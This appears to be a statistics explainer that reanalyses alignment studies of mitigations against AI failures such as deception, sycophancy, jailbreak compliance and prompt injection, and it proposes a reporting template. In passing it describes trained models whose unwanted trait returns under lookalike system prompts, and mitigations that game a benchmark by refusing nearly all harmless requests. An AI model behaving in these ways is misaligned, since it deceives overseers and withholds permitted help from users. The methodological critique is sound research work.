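The paper's summary relies on an average over the nine setups. Riché and colleagues first rescale each score and cut it off at 0 and 1, so a method that produced more of the unwanted trait than ordinary training did counts as having no effect in that setup rather than a harmful one. They argue that a developer could leave the method out in such a case, but the developer would first have to know about the harm. They also say the intervals around the averages are too wide for firm conclusions beyond these setups.

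The choice of setups affects the comparison with inoculation prompting. In three of the nine setups, the researchers deliberately picked traits that a prompt cannot reliably draw out, a known weakness of this older technique. These setups help show when prompts fail, but they also lower the average for prompting.

The follow-up raises a more serious doubt about the earlier results. In three setups, models trained with inoculation prompts showed the unwanted trait again when the system prompt resembled the training prompt, even when its meaning was the opposite, as in "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". The basic adapter produced no new such triggers in those setups. An evaluation that uses only a neutral system prompt misses this problem, so a high count of successes in such evaluations would overstate how thoroughly inoculation had removed the behaviour.

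### What it means when error bars do not overlap

Readers often judge a chart by whether the error bars overlap. When the bars for two versions only just fail to overlap, the p-values are very different across these three papers. The table shows these one-sided p-values.

| Source | What the bars cover | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Lowest to highest of three runs | 0.05 |
| Wichers and colleagues | One standard error either side, five runs | 0.10 to 0.19 |
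| Riché and colleagues | 95 percent interval over responses, one run | 0.003 to 0.025 |

The answers are given as ranges because they depend on whether the two versions have equally long bars. The last row looks the strongest but supports the narrowest claim, since it concerns one trained model of each kind. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, that row's range for the misalignment setups becomes 0.05 to 0.12.

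### Ten failures, ten methods

Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents trained one of five small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so most failures shared a model with another. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks of about 200 items each, and could not see a further benchmark for each failure. The baseline was the untrained model.

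This design differs from the usual one because it uses a different method for each failure. The number of successes therefore measures how reliably the search finds a method that works, but it doesn't show that any single mitigation works in many settings.

The scores on the visible benchmarks can't provide valid p-values, because the winning method for each failure is the best of roughly 150 scored on those same benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that this biases the winner's score upwards. The scores still give some information about how evenly a method's gains are spread across benchmarks. The winning method for deception closed 82 percent of the gap to a perfect score, by the geometric mean of three benchmarks. Since no method can close more than 100 percent of the gap on any benchmark, this one must have closed at least 0.82³, or 55 percent, on each.

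The hidden benchmarks are the better test. The top method on the visible benchmarks did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden ones. The paper plots the sizes of these improvements but does not give the numbers, so the calculation can use only the direction of each result. A favourable direction alone has a p-value of 0.5, and with p-values that large, Fisher's and Bonferroni's functions both give a lower bound of zero on the number of benchmarks where the method works. Counting the favourable results, as for the nine adapter setups, gives a much higher bound.

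| Claim | Ten of ten favourable | Nine of ten favourable |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| At least 2 of 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| At least 3 of 10 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| At least 4 of 10 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| At least 5 of 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| At least 6 of 10 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| At least 7 of 10 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The test supports a reduction in at least six of the ten failures, whereas Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods significantly reduce all ten. One unfavourable result would have cut the bound from six to three, so a phrase like "almost every", which they use for their conversational audits, is too vague for this calculation. Exact scores for each failure might well support a bound above six, and without them Holm's procedure can't be used to identify any specific failure as reduced.

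Independence is plausible, since each failure has its own trained model and the hidden tests are mostly different, though two use the same collection of text-adventure games. A greater concern is that the researchers chose target models with a lot of room to improve. If they used the same baseline scores for that choice and for the final comparison, even a useless method would win more than half the time. If its chance of winning were 60 percent, the bound would fall to five.

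In the audits, an auditing model held 100 conversations with each of several models, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. For deception, the winning method scored 5.65 ± 0.61 and a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.42 ± 0.64. If these are 95 percent intervals, dividing the margins by 1.96 gives standard errors of 0.31 and 0.33, and the standard error of the difference is 0.45. The winning method did worse by 0.23 points, so a one-sided test of whether it was better gives p = 0.70.

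Testing the mitigation itself would require the same figures for the untrained model in all ten failures. Averages without intervals would have been enough for a cautious test. Scores between 1 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most about 4.5, so an average over 100 independent conversations has a standard error of at most 0.45. Any improvement of more than about 1.1 points would therefore be significant at alpha 0.05.

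### A real mitigation B, and a hidden cost

One follow-up experiment produced a result that closely resembles the invented mitigation B. Chen and colleagues let a team of agents optimise against a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model processes). The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks from the same suite, it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, so it made performance on the second worse. The average across the three benchmarks is 20 percent.

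For "at least two of three", the test discards the large success and combines the other two p-values. The 11.9 percent decline has a p-value above 0.5. The other result closed 2.0 percent of the gap, which on about 200 pass-or-fail items is a net gain of at most four, so its p-value is at least about 0.06. Fisher's function then gives a combined p-value of at least 0.14, so the lower bound on the number of settings where the mitigation works can't exceed one.

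The same pattern appeared when three teams each optimised against one jailbreak benchmark. None of the winning methods changed the average over three unseen benchmarks by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some rejected methods scored very well on the target benchmark by refusing nearly everything; one complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests.

The partial conjunction test can also check for harm in the main experiment. A method passed the capability check unless its 95 percent interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. When the intervals are equally wide, failing requires a drop of about 2.8 standard errors, so a method can pass despite a fairly large loss. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods. The check used the same 200 prompts every time.

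| Target model | Methods with a drop of 9.5 to 12.0 points | Other methods with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Prompt injection | Sycophancy, reward hacking |
| Phi-4-mini | Jailbreaks, privacy violation | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hallucination | Power seeking |
| Gemma-2-2B | Deception | |
| Olmo-3-7B | | Social bias, concealing uncertainty |

With 200 prompts for each model, the unpaired standard error of a difference is at most 5 points. A drop of 9.5 points has a one-sided p-value of at most 0.029, and a drop of 12 points has one of at most 0.008. The other five methods have p-values below 0.5. Fisher's function gives a p-value of 0.001 for a loss in at least one of the ten methods, 0.009 for at least two, 0.03 for at least three and 0.10 for at least four. The lower bound on the number of methods with a loss is therefore three.

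But all ten comparisons use the same prompts, and methods for the same target model also share a baseline score. Bonferroni's function, which allows for this dependence, gives a p-value of 0.08 for "at least one loss" and a lower bound of zero on the number of losses. The evidence of a loss is suggestive but not conclusive. Chen and colleagues say that their methods largely preserve capability, but also that the check can rule out only a collapse. The five methods with the largest drops would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points.

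The same study includes one mitigation that covers all ten failures. Claude Sonnet 5 produced about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on the combined audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. To tell how many of the ten failures improved, a reader needs the scores for each failure before and after training, because the combined scores don't separate them.

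### A reporting template

A reader can check a report's count of improved settings if the report includes the items in the left column. The right column gives these items for the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, which makes that experiment's weak points easy to see.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about trained models or a training method | Trained models |
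| The settings, and who fixed the list and when | Two inoculated models, each under two system prompts; no list published in advance |
| The baseline | The same model trained on the same data without inoculation |
| Training runs of each version | One |
| Independent prompts, and answers per prompt | 100 prompts with one answer each (assumed) |
| The score of every run in every setting | The eight rates in the table above |
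| What the error bars cover | Variation between responses only |
| Versions of the mitigation tried, and how one was chosen | One prompt for each trait |
| One-sided p-value for each setting, and the test used | At most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in each, exact McNemar's test |
| Prompts, baselines, judges or trained models that settings share | One baseline model for all four settings; each inoculated model used twice |
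| Combining function, and p-value for each *r* | Bonferroni; at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for every *r* |
| Lower bound and *n*, and the settings that Holm's procedure names | Four of four; all four named |
| Checks for harm, with margins | No margin set |

If a paper has room for only one addition, it should be the score of every run in every setting, preferably in a downloadable file. Readers could then calculate the p-values themselves and choose a combining function that suits the dependence between settings.
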